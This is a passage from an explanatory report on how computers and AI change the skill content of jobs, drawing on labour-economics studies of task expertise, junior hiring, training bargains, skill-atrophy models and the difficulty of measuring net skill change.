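Online shopping also greatly increased demand for warehouse work, which probably explains much of the growth in the number of inventory clerks. But growing demand should have raised their pay, so it can't explain why their pay fell. Autor and Thompson also acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen instead because software made them so productive that firms needed fewer.

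In the model, machines take over the easier skilled tasks first, then the harder ones. Pay in a skilled occupation rises during this process, then drops suddenly when machines take over its hardest task, because anyone can do the work that is left. If AI followed this path, an occupation could benefit for years and then lose out abruptly. Automation can also start with the harder tasks. Autor and Thompson describe how Amazon's inventory systems removed much of the thinking from warehouse jobs. The company now plans to replace many of those jobs with robots, which could leave fewer people doing more technical and better-paid work.

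The pattern in the two clerical jobs held on average across the 303 occupations. Autor and Thompson found that a rise of one standard deviation in the expertise an occupation required went with about 18% higher pay, and that a rise of a tenth of a standard deviation went with about 5% lower employment. But changes in expertise accounted for only about 4% of the variation in pay growth that their other measures left unexplained, so the theory does not reliably predict what will happen to any particular job.

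Expertise and pay could have risen together for some other reason. To check, Autor and Thompson calculated how each occupation's expertise score would have changed if it had lost all the routine tasks it had in 1977 and nothing else had changed. Relative to other jobs, pay later fell in occupations where this calculation predicted a loss of expertise and rose where it predicted a gain. That makes it more likely that automation caused the changes in pay.

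The equivalent result for employment appears only after excluding four occupations where employment collapsed, including telephone operators. These cases don't fit the theory, which assumes that every job includes some work that only people can do. If AI can do a whole job, there is no remaining work whose skill level matters.

These results are about jobs, and the skills of the people in them may have changed less. There were half a million fewer accounting clerks in 2018 than in 1980. If the less expert clerks left, the average skill in the occupation would have risen without anyone learning anything.

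Computers greatly changed how much skill many occupations required, but the gains and losses nearly cancelled out across the workforce. The expertise that the average job required rose by less than a hundredth of a standard deviation per decade, which fits Spenner's earlier finding of little net change.

### What would be left without the tasks people give to AI

AI may not repeat this pattern, because it can take over different tasks. Earlier software could only follow rules that programmers wrote down. Autor and Thompson think the most important difference with AI is that it can learn to do things people can't fully explain, such as making a compelling argument. In many professional jobs, these were the difficult tasks that computers left to people.

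In the January edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) tried to estimate which tasks AI is taking. It used O*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks in each occupation, to identify the tasks that people brought to its assistant, Claude. O*NET doesn't record how much education each task requires, so Anthropic trained a model to predict this from the task's wording, using the typical education level of each occupation. Legal secretaries usually need 12 years of schooling, but the model predicted 17.7 years for one of their tasks, searching for laws and court decisions relevant to a case. Lawyers and paralegals do similar work.

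The tasks people brought to Claude required an average of 14.4 years of schooling, compared with 13.2 for all tasks in the economy. Anthropic concludes that removing the tasks brought to Claude would at first deskill jobs overall.

Technical writers would lose tasks such as analysing developments in a field to decide what needs revising (18.7 years) and keep easier ones such as drawing sketches (13.6). Travel agents would no longer plan and sell tours (13.5 years) but would still collect payments (11.5). Real estate managers would keep the harder tasks of arranging loans, negotiating with architects and meeting with boards, while AI kept their sales records and compared their rents with the market.

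People use Claude more in occupations that require more education, so the gap between 14.4 and 13.2 years doesn't show that AI takes the hard part of most jobs. Suppose an economy consists of a lawyer, whose two tasks require 17 and 19 years of schooling, and a cleaner, whose two tasks require 10 each. If AI takes the lawyer's easier task, the average for the remaining tasks falls from 14 to 13, even though the lawyer's job now requires more skill and the cleaner's hasn't changed. Comparisons within an occupation, such as those for travel agents, are therefore better evidence than the overall average.

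Using Claude for a task also doesn't necessarily mean giving the task up. In about half of the conversations, people worked on the task with Claude instead of handing it over. Anthropic notes that a teacher who uses Claude for a lecture may spend just as much time delivering it. The tasks that AI doesn't take over may also not be enough to make a job. Many travellers already buy their tickets online, so a travel agent who only printed tickets and took payments would be more likely to lose the job than to keep a less skilled version of it.

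The number of tasks AI covers can be misleading too. Claude covered only two of data entry workers' nine tasks, but one of them, entering data from documents, takes up most of their time. It covered half of microbiologists' tasks but not laboratory research, which takes them the longest.

Years of schooling are also an imperfect measure of skill. Anthropic's model gives a low score to connecting wires to a circuit breaker, which many people with university degrees couldn't do safely. The same bias could make classroom teaching look less skilled than the grading and research that AI might take over from teachers, and so exaggerate deskilling in that job.

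Claude also failed more often at longer tasks. When businesses used it through their own software, it succeeded at about 60% of tasks that would take a person less than an hour and about 45% of those that would take five hours or more. Anthropic suggests that AI could therefore make professionals more valuable, because somebody has to understand its work and judge whether it is good enough. These figures come from November 2025, and newer models fail less often, so professionals may not keep this advantage.

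For the March edition of the Index, Anthropic (2026) studied how people used Claude in February. In June, Anthropic (2026) reported the first results of a survey that asks people how they think AI is changing their work. Conversation records alone can't show whether a task has left anyone's job.

### What employers now ask for

Tracking changes in job requirements is a more direct test than imagining jobs without certain tasks. Cantarella, Molinari and Strozzi (2026), in *Becoming The Man Without Qualities?*, used O*NET's records of the abilities, skills and knowledge that American jobs required from 2011 to 2025. They measured each capability's exposure to AI in two ways, one based on how well generative AI performed on benchmark tests and the other on how much attention scientists and the public paid to AI.

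Within occupations, greater exposure to AI went with higher proficiency requirements for some capabilities, but more exposed occupations also came to require a narrower range of capabilities overall. The claims handler, for example, might have to become a better negotiator but no longer need to know anything about record-keeping. Her job would then demand more skill in fewer areas, so calling it either deskilled or upskilled would describe only part of the change. Specialising could also leave her more vulnerable, because she would have fewer other skills to offer an employer if AI later became able to settle disputes.

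This study found an association, so AI may not have caused either change. Generative AI came into wide use only towards the end of the period, and some occupations may have been growing more specialised anyway.

Job advertisements can show changes sooner. *Displacement or Complementarity?* (Zakerinia, Chen and Srinivasan, 2025) found that generative AI reduced both demand for workers and skill requirements in jobs made up of structured mental tasks, while both rose in jobs where people work with AI. SUFE Academic Newsletter's *Enhance or Eliminate?*, which draws on nearly all US vacancies from 2019 to March 2025, puts the fall in demand at 13% for the jobs most open to automation and the rise at 20% for more analytical, technical or creative work.

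This differs from Autor and Thompson's findings on computers, where jobs that came to require less expertise tended to gain workers. One possible reason is that less skilled people had almost four decades to move into inventory work, whereas job advertisements reflect what employers want now. Another is that automation reduces the amount of work as well as changing its difficulty. Autor and Thompson found that if two occupations changed equally in expertise, the one whose number of tasks grew by 10% more typically had about 14% more employment growth. If AI takes over a large part of a job, an employer may need fewer people for the rest, however easy it is.

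*Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) found that firms' demand for workers holds up better when AI's abilities are concentrated in a few of a job's tasks than when they are spread across all of them. Suppose AI can do 40% of the work in each of two jobs that have five equal tasks. In the first, it does two tasks completely, so the worker can put all her time into the other three. In the second, it does 40% of every task, so she has no untouched task to move to. The paper also found only modest effects on total employment, because firms that adopted AI became more productive and hired more people elsewhere.

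Two studies give good reason to doubt that AI caused much of the fall in job advertisements. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) found no statistically significant change in postings or layoffs in more exposed occupations as generative AI spread. Iscenko and Millet, cited in Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, found that postings fell more in exposed occupations, but that the fall began in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. They think rising interest rates fit the timing better.

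Interest rates are a less obvious explanation for changes in the skills employers list than for changes in the number of vacancies. Burning Glass Institute's *Beyond the Binary*, which draws on millions of job postings, reports that demand was 16% more likely to decline for skills exposed to automation than for other skills. It also finds that AI is replacing some skills and supporting others within the same job. An economic slowdown could produce part of this by changing which jobs employers advertise, and employers may list skills they don't need. Still, the skills listed are closer to evidence of changing skill requirements than vacancy counts are.

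The studies of computers and AI reach different conclusions about the net effect on skill, but all find that it varies a great deal between jobs, and some find both increases and decreases within the same job. Their results are also good reason to distrust forecasts based only on how much of a job AI can do. None tested whether the workers became more or less able.

### New tasks can reverse the result

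Anthropic's estimate depends heavily on the assumption that no new tasks replace those AI takes. Its researchers removed tasks from an existing list and added none. Autor and Thompson's formal model also has no new tasks, but their data include them, and these new tasks sometimes reverse the result.

By 2018, file clerks, for example, had lost tasks such as operating a keypunch, which recorded data by making holes in cards. These tasks scored lower for expertise than the rest of the job, so losing them raised the job's average by 0.23 standard deviations. But the clerks had also gained tasks such as typing file numbers into a computer, which scored even lower and reduced the average by 0.28. The overall result was slight deskilling, although looking only at the lost tasks would have suggested upskilling.

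New tasks are usually more demanding than the ones that disappear. Autor and Thompson classified about two-thirds of the tasks that disappeared between 1977 and 2018 as routine, and 77% of those that appeared as abstract, a category that includes analysis and management. New work also tends to pay well because few people have the necessary expertise, according to research by Autor and three colleagues described in the MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* New work can come from government decisions as well as inventions. The factories that the United States built during the Second World War seem to have helped local people move into more expert and better-paid work.

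Checking AI's output is the most obvious new task. Suppose AI settles the insurance company's disputed claims and the claims handler, whose average had fallen to 3.75, now reviews its decisions. If spotting a bad decision takes as much skill as making a good one, the new task scores 10 and her average returns to 5. If she only has to click "approve", it scores 1 and her average falls further, to 3.2. Even if the task should score 10, her employer may treat it as a 1 and hire someone who can't do it properly.

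The new work may also go to other people, as it often did after earlier machines. Autor and Thompson reject the idea that there is a fixed amount of new expertise for people to acquire, which they call the "lump of expertise fallacy". But they doubt that radiologists whom AI outperforms will become AI researchers.

AI could take over the new tasks too. If it learned to review decisions as well as make them, the claims handler's average would return to 3.75.

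## Whether beginners still get practice, and what happens to a society if they do not

When a machine takes over an insurance company's filing, the claims handler's remaining work takes more skill on average. But newcomers may have learned the business by filing letters and reading them. Beginners usually start with a job's easiest tasks, so AI can raise the skill a job requires while removing the practice that used to prepare people for it.

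### Paying for training with simple work

The researcher Matt Beane opens his essay *Why the Expert-Novice Bond Matters in the Age of Intelligent Technology* with a twelve-year-old apprenticed to a sculptor in ancient Athens. The apprentice fetches lumber, hauls marble, cleans up and watches the master work. Junior lawyers and bankers have a similar arrangement. The economist Gary Becker argued that employers won't pay to teach skills that are useful elsewhere, because a rival can hire the trainee once she has learned them. The trainee has to pay instead, but few beginners have the money, so they pay by working for less than their work is worth.

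Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, an essay by the economist Luis Garicano, gives the example of a law firm that bills $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer to review contracts. The fees cover her salary and help pay for her training. If AI can review the contracts in minutes, she has much less to offer in return for training.

Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, worked out when this bargain survives. AI raises the floor, because a trainee is useful only once she can do better than AI alone. It can also raise the ceiling, because a fully trained person may produce more with AI. In the revised version of *Training in the Age of AI*, training is certain to be at least as profitable as it was before AI if

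output of a fully trained person ÷ output of a beginner who knows just enough to outperform AI > e ≈ 2.718

Suppose a trained lawyer brings in $900 an hour and a beginner who can just outperform AI brings in $300. The ratio is 3, so the bargain is safe. If AI improves and a beginner must bring in $400 to outperform it, the ratio falls to 2.25 and the bargain is no longer guaranteed. If the same AI also lets the trained lawyer bring in $1,200, the ratio returns to 3.

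A simplified version of the bargain shows where e comes from. Suppose a trainee earns nothing until her training ends, but can leave at any time and earn whatever her current knowledge is worth. The firm has to teach her slowly enough that she never gains by leaving. If X is her output once fully trained, T is the length of the training and r is the interest rate, her output at time t can be at most X·e^(−r(T−t)). The firm's total profit, discounted to the start, is T·X·e^(−rT). Profit is highest when T = 1/r, which is five years at an interest rate of 20%. Her output then starts at X/e.

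An AI that can only do work worth less than X/e doesn't affect this bargain, because the firm would have taught the trainee that much on the first day anyway. With a better AI, the firm has to start her at a higher level, so it has less left to teach in exchange for her work. The bargain weakens gradually as the ratio of X to the value of the AI's work falls below e. If X stays the same, training is 31% shorter at a ratio of 2, but the firm's profit from it is only 6% lower. At 1.2, training is 82% shorter and the profit is 59% lower. In practice the bargain could fail well before the ratio reaches 1, because teaching also takes up experienced people's time.

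This result depends on trainees being unable to pay in any other way. That is roughly true, since a bank can't easily check what a law firm will teach someone or repossess the training afterwards. But people do borrow for law school. In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Luis Rayo suggests that trainees could agree to work for lower pay for a long time afterwards, governments could subsidise training, or universities could teach students enough to start above the floor.

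Beginners can also lose practice without losing their jobs. Beane found this in a 2019 study of surgical trainees in hospitals that had bought robots. In a traditional operation the surgeon needs help, so the trainee takes part. With a robot, the surgeon can control the instruments alone from a console, and letting a trainee take over slows the operation. Many trainees mostly watched. The few who became skilled often learned unofficially, by rehearsing for long hours on simulators or operating with little supervision. These robots were not AI, but a junior programmer whose senior colleague gives the simple work to an AI agent may lose practice in much the same way.

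### Who learns from whom

Ide (2025) argues in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* that a society could keep every junior job and still lose skill. He focuses on tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down and which people learn by working beside someone who has it. In his model, each expert's project consists of N routine tasks. Machines do I of them and beginners do the other N − I. A beginner becomes exactly as skilled as the expert she worked for, and later trains beginners of her own.

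The best experts' methods spread only if each of them trains more than one beginner, so N − I must be greater than 1. In the long run, output grows from one generation of trainees to the next by a factor of

1 + g = (N − I)^θ

where θ is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when exceptionally skilled experts are more common. More automation raises I, so the best experts take on fewer beginners. The others find work with less skilled experts, learn less from them and later have less to teach.

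Ide illustrates this with N = 2.7, I = 1 and θ = 0.5, which makes output grow by about 30% per generation. If machines take over another half a task, growth falls to about 10%. Output is 68% higher at first, because the machines do the work better and more experts can afford to run projects. But after three generations, it is slightly lower than it would have been without the extra automation. These numbers are not estimates for any real economy.

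There is some evidence that beginners learn from the people they work beside. Ide cites a study by Emanuel and colleagues of engineers at a large company. Younger engineers got more feedback when they shared an office with experienced ones, and later wrote better code. AI may also pass on know-how. The customer-support assistant spread the best agents' methods to workers who might never have met those agents. If other tools can do the same, it matters less whom a beginner works for.

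The result also reverses if AI saves experts so much supervision time that the best ones can run more projects and take on more beginners in total. Ide thinks the early evidence fits his gloomier case better, but he has only anecdotal reports that graduates are moving to smaller, less prestigious firms, and nobody has systematically tracked where they go.

### Whether employers are hiring fewer beginners

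More is known about how many young people have jobs. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month. It ranks occupations by how much of the work AI could do and divides them into fifths. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed fifths fell by about 11% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, while employment in the other three grew by about 10%. Employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% below where it would be if it had grown as fast as in the others.

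The gap was 15% in July 2025. Earlier versions of the study reported 13% and 16%, but those figures were calculated differently, with an adjustment for events at each firm. Comparing them with the new 19% would exaggerate how fast the gap has grown.

Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%, compared with 6% across the whole sample, so there is no sign of mass job losses. The gap among young workers comes mainly from employers hiring fewer of them, not from more of them leaving or being dismissed.

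Critics have other explanations for the fall in hiring. Iscenko and Millet, for example, point to rising interest rates, which made expansion more expensive. Technology firms also hired heavily in 2021 and may have been correcting for that. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the gap remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations, or account for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates. The gap also kept widening until mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked. This is probably the best evidence against both explanations, since a correction for the 2021 hiring should also have ended by then.

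Other problems are harder to dismiss. Exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged during the pandemic, although the exposed ones had roughly regained their old relative position by November 2022. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data. The main sample includes only firms that appear in the records throughout, so it leaves out new firms, where some beginners may have found work.

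The gap also shrinks when the researchers account for how much education each occupation requires. This could mean something other than AI has hurt graduates. But AI is especially good at things people learn from books, so education may be part of the reason it affects some jobs more than others. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger compared firms instead of occupations. Their data came from the résumés of 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms, according to *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations* (Friebel, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Ide reports that junior employment fell by 9% at firms that adopted generative AI, relative to firms that didn't, while senior employment was unaffected. Higher interest rates can't easily explain this unless they hit adopters harder. But firms choose whether to adopt AI, and a firm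 that already planned to manage with fewer juniors might be more likely to adopt it.

The evidence from other countries is less clear. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found that early-career employment had declined, but firms that adopted AI mostly reorganised their work instead of cutting staff. In Brazil, de Souza found that AI seemed to displace younger workers in administrative jobs and help those in production.

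Fewer young Americans are probably entering the occupations most exposed to AI, and AI is plausibly part of the reason. But employment figures don't measure how much practice beginners get. The surgical trainees whom Beane studied would all have counted as employed, though many got little practice. A firm that hires half as many juniors could also give each of them more interesting work and more of a senior colleague's attention.

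### How many beginners a profession needs

A fall in junior hiring leads to a shortage of experts only if it leaves too few people to replace those who retire. In the model that Friebel and colleagues use, a profession keeps a steady number of seniors when

juniors per senior = d_h ÷ [(1 − d_l) × q]

Here d_h is the share of seniors who leave each year, d_l is the share of juniors who leave, and q is the chance that a junior learns enough in a year to become a senior. If 10% of seniors and 20% of juniors leave each year, and 5% of juniors qualify, the profession needs 2.5 juniors per senior.

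Productivity doesn't appear in this formula, so if AI only raises productivity, the firms in the model eventually return to the same ratio. At first, though, they may need so few people that they stop hiring juniors. Some years later they run short of seniors and hire a lot of juniors, which can lead to another glut. The people who look for their first job during the freeze become what Friebel and colleagues call a "lost cohort", while those who come just after them do unusually well.

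AI could also change how fast people learn. If it doubled q to 10%, the profession would need only 1.25 juniors per senior, and a permanent fall in hiring would do no harm. If it halved q to 2.5%, the profession would need five juniors per senior, and employers might be hiring fewer beginners just when they needed more.

The evidence doesn't settle which way q is moving, since people learned less with AI in some experiments and more in others.

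### How sensible choices can create a skill trap

A profession can also end up short of skill because its members choose to rely on AI. In *The AI Skill Trap* (Cai, 2026), each worker decides what share of her work to give to AI by weighing better results today against the skill she will have later.

If α is the share of work a person gives to AI, she learns

(1 − α) + α × c

times as much from the work as she would by doing all of it herself. The number c is less than 1, because people learn less from work that AI does. If c were 0.25, someone who gave AI 80% of her work would learn 40% as much. Her existing knowledge also goes out of date as conditions change, so if she learns too slowly, she becomes less skilled.

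Beginners make the most mistakes, so they gain the most from using AI. Relying on it slows their learning, which gives them a reason to keep using it. Within the same job, people who start above a certain level of skill do most of the work themselves and become experts, while those who start below it come to depend on AI. They stay dependent because too little of their careers would remain to make up for the time spent rebuilding their skill.

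Cai adds that AI learns from records of what people have done. Experts can add something new to those records when they make decisions themselves, but AI's decisions mostly repeat what the records already contain. Each person who relies on AI therefore makes AI slightly worse for everyone else. Nobody has a reason to take this into account, because one person's effect is tiny.

Cai estimates the loss by comparing an economy where people choose for themselves with one where an imaginary planner chooses for them and, unlike them, considers the effect on AI.

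| | People choose for themselves | Planner chooses |
|---|---|---|
| **New workers start at varied skill levels** | | |
| Average share of work given to AI | 73% | 40% |
| Average skill | 20.3 | 23.8 |
| **All new workers start at the bottom** | | |
| Average share of work given to AI | 88% | 39% |
| Average skill | 16.8 | 21.7 |

People are better off in the long run under the planner, by 7.2% if new workers start at varied levels and 11.8% if they all start at the bottom. But they first have to accept worse results while they rebuild their skills. When Cai includes this period, the gains shrink to about 1.5% and 0.3%. The planner also leaves some of the least skilled people dependent on AI, because the losses from helping them recover would outweigh the benefits.

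The trap depends on heavy AI use slowing people's learning. There is fairly good evidence that it does for beginners, including the trial with Turkish pupils. Many people also seem to use AI heavily. Fan cites an Anthropic analysis of 574,740 student conversations, about 47% of which were direct requests with little further engagement. Cai shows that the trap still occurs if moderate AI use speeds up learning, as long as handing everything over to AI slows it down.

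The claim that AI needs a steady supply of new human decisions is less certain. Cai cites research by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, who found that weekly contributions to Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, fell by 25% after ChatGPT came out. This doesn't show that AI got worse as a result. Cai accepts that the problem is smaller in fields such as formal mathematics, where a computer can check an answer and AI can learn from its own attempts. It is more serious in areas like business strategy, where nobody may know for years whether the advice was good.

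If AI doesn't need these records, individuals can still fall into the trap, but doing so wouldn't make AI worse for everyone else. That would remove Cai's main reason for intervention.

### Lock-in and knowledge collapse

Two models from late 2026 reach a similar result without assuming that people plan ahead. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) describes people who look at how well someone else is doing and sometimes copy that person's way of working. Working unaided builds skill, and using AI erodes it. The reward for unaided work depends on the worker's skill. The reward for AI-assisted work is the same for every user, and it falls as more people use AI because their work becomes more alike.

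The population can settle either with little AI and high skill or with a lot of AI and low skill if

b_h × (1 − η) − c > 8m

The first term is how much value an expert's unaided work loses if her skill falls to its lowest level, η. Here c is how much value AI-assisted work loses when everyone uses AI, and m is how often people change their way of working for no particular reason. Lock-in can therefore happen if lost skill pushes people towards AI much more strongly than unoriginal work pushes them away from it.

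Returning to unaided work is harder than adopting AI. In one of the illustrations, where expert work is worth 1, most people switch to AI-assisted work only when its basic value rises to about 0.93. They don't switch back until that value falls to about 0.33, because they have lost the skill that made unaided work worthwhile.

The same model can produce a split between skilled and dependent people. If people often switch between working with AI and working unaided, they all end up with similar skill and lock-in is stronger. If they rarely switch, those who work unaided stay highly skilled while AI users lose most of their ability. Lock-in is then weaker, because others can still copy the experts. Two societies with the same average skill could therefore have very different chances of recovering.

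Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, looks more closely at how a population might return to unaided work. The first person to give up AI has very little skill left. She has to work badly for a while, and nobody will want to copy her until she improves. Whether others follow depends on how quickly people relearn a skill compared with how quickly they change their habits. If ρ is the ratio of these speeds, a return becomes possible when the value of AI-assisted work falls below roughly

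ρ ÷ (1 + ρ)

of the value of expert work. When ρ is 0.4, a more exact calculation puts this at 0.32. When relearning is twice as fast, it rises to 0.49, so AI doesn't have to become nearly as unattractive before people go back. The speed at which people forget doesn't affect this threshold. Lambiotte also finds that a temporary advantage, such as a period of low prices, can leave a population relying on AI after the advantage has gone.

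Both results depend heavily on the assumption that skill makes no difference to how well people work with AI. This may be close to true for simple writing tasks, but not for jobs such as medical coding or credit-card sales. Where experts get more out of AI than beginners, they have a reason to keep their skills, and lock-in is less likely.

In the models, practice is also all or nothing, and anyone who uses AI loses the skill steadily. Citing earlier research, Frigerio and colleagues say that cognitive skills can halve within weeks or months of disuse. But AI users may still practise part of the task. Experienced Norwegian doctors showed no clear loss of skill after a period of working with AI, though they had still done every examination themselves.

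Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) are more concerned with the loss of shared knowledge, which they call knowledge collapse. In their model, as Ide describes it, AI agents replace some of the effort people put into learning, and this erodes the stock of public knowledge. The AI doesn't have to get worse for this to happen. Cai points out that its accuracy in the model is fixed regardless of what people do.

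This result holds only if people produce something useful to others when they learn for themselves, and AI doesn't replace what they produce. The first condition is plausible. A programmer who works out why a program crashes may post the answer online, and the fall in contributions to Stack Overflow suggests that fewer now do. But this is weak evidence of a collapse, because some of the missing posts may have repeated old answers. AI can also find new answers. If companies and users publish these, public knowledge could grow even while people put less effort into learning. Fewer people might understand it, though.

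### When an employer gains by keeping people in practice

These models mostly leave out employers who deliberately keep their staff skilled. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, consider an employer whose AI does a task better than its workers but sometimes fails. Involving the workers more makes the work slower or worse today, but keeps them able to take over when the AI can't do the job.

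In the simplest case, paying for practice benefits an employer if the yearly chance of an AI failure, multiplied by the loss a practised person would prevent, exceeds the yearly cost of practice. Suppose practice costs $3,000 a year and a practised person would save the firm $50,000 when the AI fails. If the AI fails once every ten years on average, practice is worth $5,000 a year and the firm should pay for it. If a better AI fails only once every 25 years, practice is worth $2,000 a year and the firm should stop. The firm would then be least prepared for the rarest failures, which is Bainbridge's problem in terms of money.

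Singh and colleagues assume that people learn best from a system that usually works but occasionally fails. If so, an employer may want to involve people most when the AI is moderately reliable, which means better AI doesn't always reduce the incentive to involve them.

Employers may also offer practice to attract staff. If firms pay similar wages for similar jobs, a worker may choose the firm where she will learn more. An employer who only wants a backup for the AI does best by training the least skilled people, who have the most to learn. An employer competing for staff has more reason to train people who are already nearly as good as the AI, because extra skill is worth more to those workers. Competition for workers could therefore increase training overall while giving beginners less.

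This works only if workers can tell which jobs will teach them something. Singh and colleagues cite surveys in which people say that learning matters when they choose a job. But people often misjudge how much they are learning, so a job in which AI makes the work go smoothly could look like an excellent place to learn. And if workers don't respond much to differences in training, Becker's old problem returns and employers invest less in training, because part of the benefit goes to the worker's next employer.

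Employers have a stronger reason to train people in skills that are useful only at their own firm. Friebel and colleagues show that when outsiders can't do a senior job as well as people promoted from within, a hiring freeze reduces the firm's future value. They quote Matt Garman, head of Amazon's cloud-computing business, who called replacing junior staff with AI "the dumbest thing I've ever heard" because ten years later nobody would have learned anything. Some employers are also changing how beginners work. According to Singh and colleagues, Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem before they use AI.

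Even a far-sighted employer will usually keep only as much skill as it needs for its own work. A hospital that keeps specialists in practice pays the full cost, though neighbouring hospitals that could borrow them also benefit. Silicon Continent suggests that competitors could share the cost of training or governments could pay part of it, as Singapore does by refunding up to 90% of wages during some certified training.

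## Why net skill change is hard to measure

A government that pays for training, as Singapore's does, would want to know whether its people are losing more skill to AI than they gain from it. No country has a figure for this, partly because nobody has collected the data and partly because some of what the figure requires is impossible to observe.

In symbols, net skill change is

N = Σ_i Σ_k w_ik × (x_ik − x⁰_ik)

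For each person i and skill k, x is how well the person does the task unaided, x⁰ is how well the same person would do it if AI had never come into use, and w is how much that skill counts. The two Σ signs sum the results over every skill and person. Tests can measure x, but so far they have done so only for a few skills and a few groups of people. Researchers can only estimate x⁰, usually from people who went without AI. Someone has to choose w, because it isn't a measurement.

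Suppose a country's office workers need two skills, drafting documents and checking them, and tests score both out of 100.

| | Before AI | Now | Now, if there had been no AI | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | 60 | 62 | 72 | −10 |
| Checking | 50 | 58 | 52 | +6 |

Workers' scores rose in both drafting and checking, but comparing scores before and after doesn't show the effect of AI. If AI had not been introduced, drafting scores would have risen a lot, perhaps because more workers had been to university, and would now be 10 points higher than they are. Checking scores would be 6 points lower. If the two skills count equally, AI has reduced the country's skill by 4 points. If checking counts for more than about 1.67 times as much as drafting (10 ÷ 6), AI has increased it. Two people who agree on every number in the table could therefore still disagree about whether the country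 is better off, because they weight the skills differently.

The weights also have to correct for differences in the tests' scoring scales. If examiners had scored checking out of 200, the same improvement would be 12 points and the unweighted total would be +2. Converting all the scores to standard deviations avoids this problem, but that only measures how large a change is relative to the differences between people, not how much it matters.

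Real estimates would also be less exact. If the loss in drafting were between 6 and 14 points and the gain in checking between 2 and 10, the country would break even when a point of checking was worth somewhere from 0.6 to 7 points of drafting. Larger studies would narrow that range, but someone would still have to choose a weight.

### What usage records leave out

Fan argues that AI companies' records of millions of conversations mostly show people using skills they already have, and give very little evidence of whether anyone is acquiring new ones. Fan calls this the "stock–formation gap" and defines seven quantities to explain it.

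| Quantity | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| S (stock) | A person is using a skill they have largely acquired | An accountant has AI draft a routine tax letter |
| F (formation) | A person is still acquiring the skill | The same accountant uses AI while learning to program |
| Z | The kind of help the tool is set up to give | Hints instead of answers |
| A | Which parts of the thinking the person actually does | She skips the hints and guesses until the program runs |
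| Y | The immediate result | A working program |
| K₀ | Unaided ability before a period of using AI | 40 out of 100 on a programming test |
| K₁ | Unaided ability afterwards | 45 out of 100 |

A company's records include the task and usually the result (Y). They also give a rough idea of how the user and the AI divided the thinking (A), since someone who asks for a finished program is probably doing less of it than someone who asks why her own program fails. But the records don't include what the user knew before and after the task (K₀ and K₁), and this can't be inferred from the result, because an accountant's program can work whether or not she understands it.

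Even K₁ − K₀ isn't the effect of AI, because the accountant might have improved by more than 5 points if she had taken an ordinary course.

The records also cover some kinds of work much better than others. Fan compared Anthropic's usage data with the education that 670 American occupations require. Average exposure to AI was 12% to 13% in occupations that need at least a bachelor's degree, and below 1% in those that need little preparation. The data describe occupations rather than individuals. A lawyer who asks about a contract could be a partner or a new trainee, so these figures don't show whether most users are experts or learners.

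It is also hard to tell from a conversation whether the person or the AI did the thinking. Fan first tried something simpler, classifying 2,644 job tasks by the kind of thinking they involve, using only the verb at the start of each description. On a sample of 100 tasks, two people who read the full descriptions agreed well, scoring 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The verb method scored only 0.49 against their judgement. Any automatic method of reading people's conversations with AI would need a similar check against human judgement.

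### Small trials and gradual changes

Experiments can measure unaided ability directly, but most of the ones in Fan's review had between a few dozen and about a thousand participants. Fan also cites Liang and colleagues' review of 56 studies, in which only 21% had enough participants to meet minimum standards for detecting an effect.

A simple trial needs about 100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, and about 1,600 in each to have the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.1. A loss of 0.1 would be hard to notice in one person, and most trials with 100 people per group would miss it. But if people lost another 0.1 each year, they would be a full standard deviation behind after ten years. Small trials therefore can't rule out a slow decline or a slow improvement.

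Following people for longer doesn't help much if the study lacks other safeguards. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times over about six months. The share who used AI daily rose from 52% to 96%, but it is hard to tell how this affected their ability because only 21, 36 and 23 people took part in the three rounds, some joined or left along the way, and there was no comparison group. Participants could also use ChatGPT on the four mathematics problems in each round, so their scores partly measure assisted performance.

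The study is more useful as a warning about relying on people to judge their own performance. Only 48% got the hardest problem right, and confidence in the answers was about 35 percentage points higher than accuracy.

### The disappearing comparison group

Researchers can test in about an hour what people can do without AI. But to learn what those people could have done if they had never used it, researchers need to compare them with others who have gone without AI for months or years, and such people are becoming hard to find.

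METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, struggled to update its finding that AI slowed experienced programmers down (METR, 2026). From August 2025, it paid 57 programmers to list tasks they planned to do on their own projects, then decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Some people refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had kept some tasks off the list for the same reason. One participant finished none of the tasks where AI was forbidden.

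METR had cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have contributed. Participants from the earlier experiment took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but the data were compatible with no effect in either group. METR considers the results unreliable and thinks AI probably saved more time than these estimates show, because the people and tasks that would have benefited most were missing.

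This experiment measured speed, and participants had to give up AI for only some of their tasks. In a trial of skill atrophy, participants might have to give it up completely for a year. Many of the heaviest users, whose skills may have changed the most, would probably refuse.

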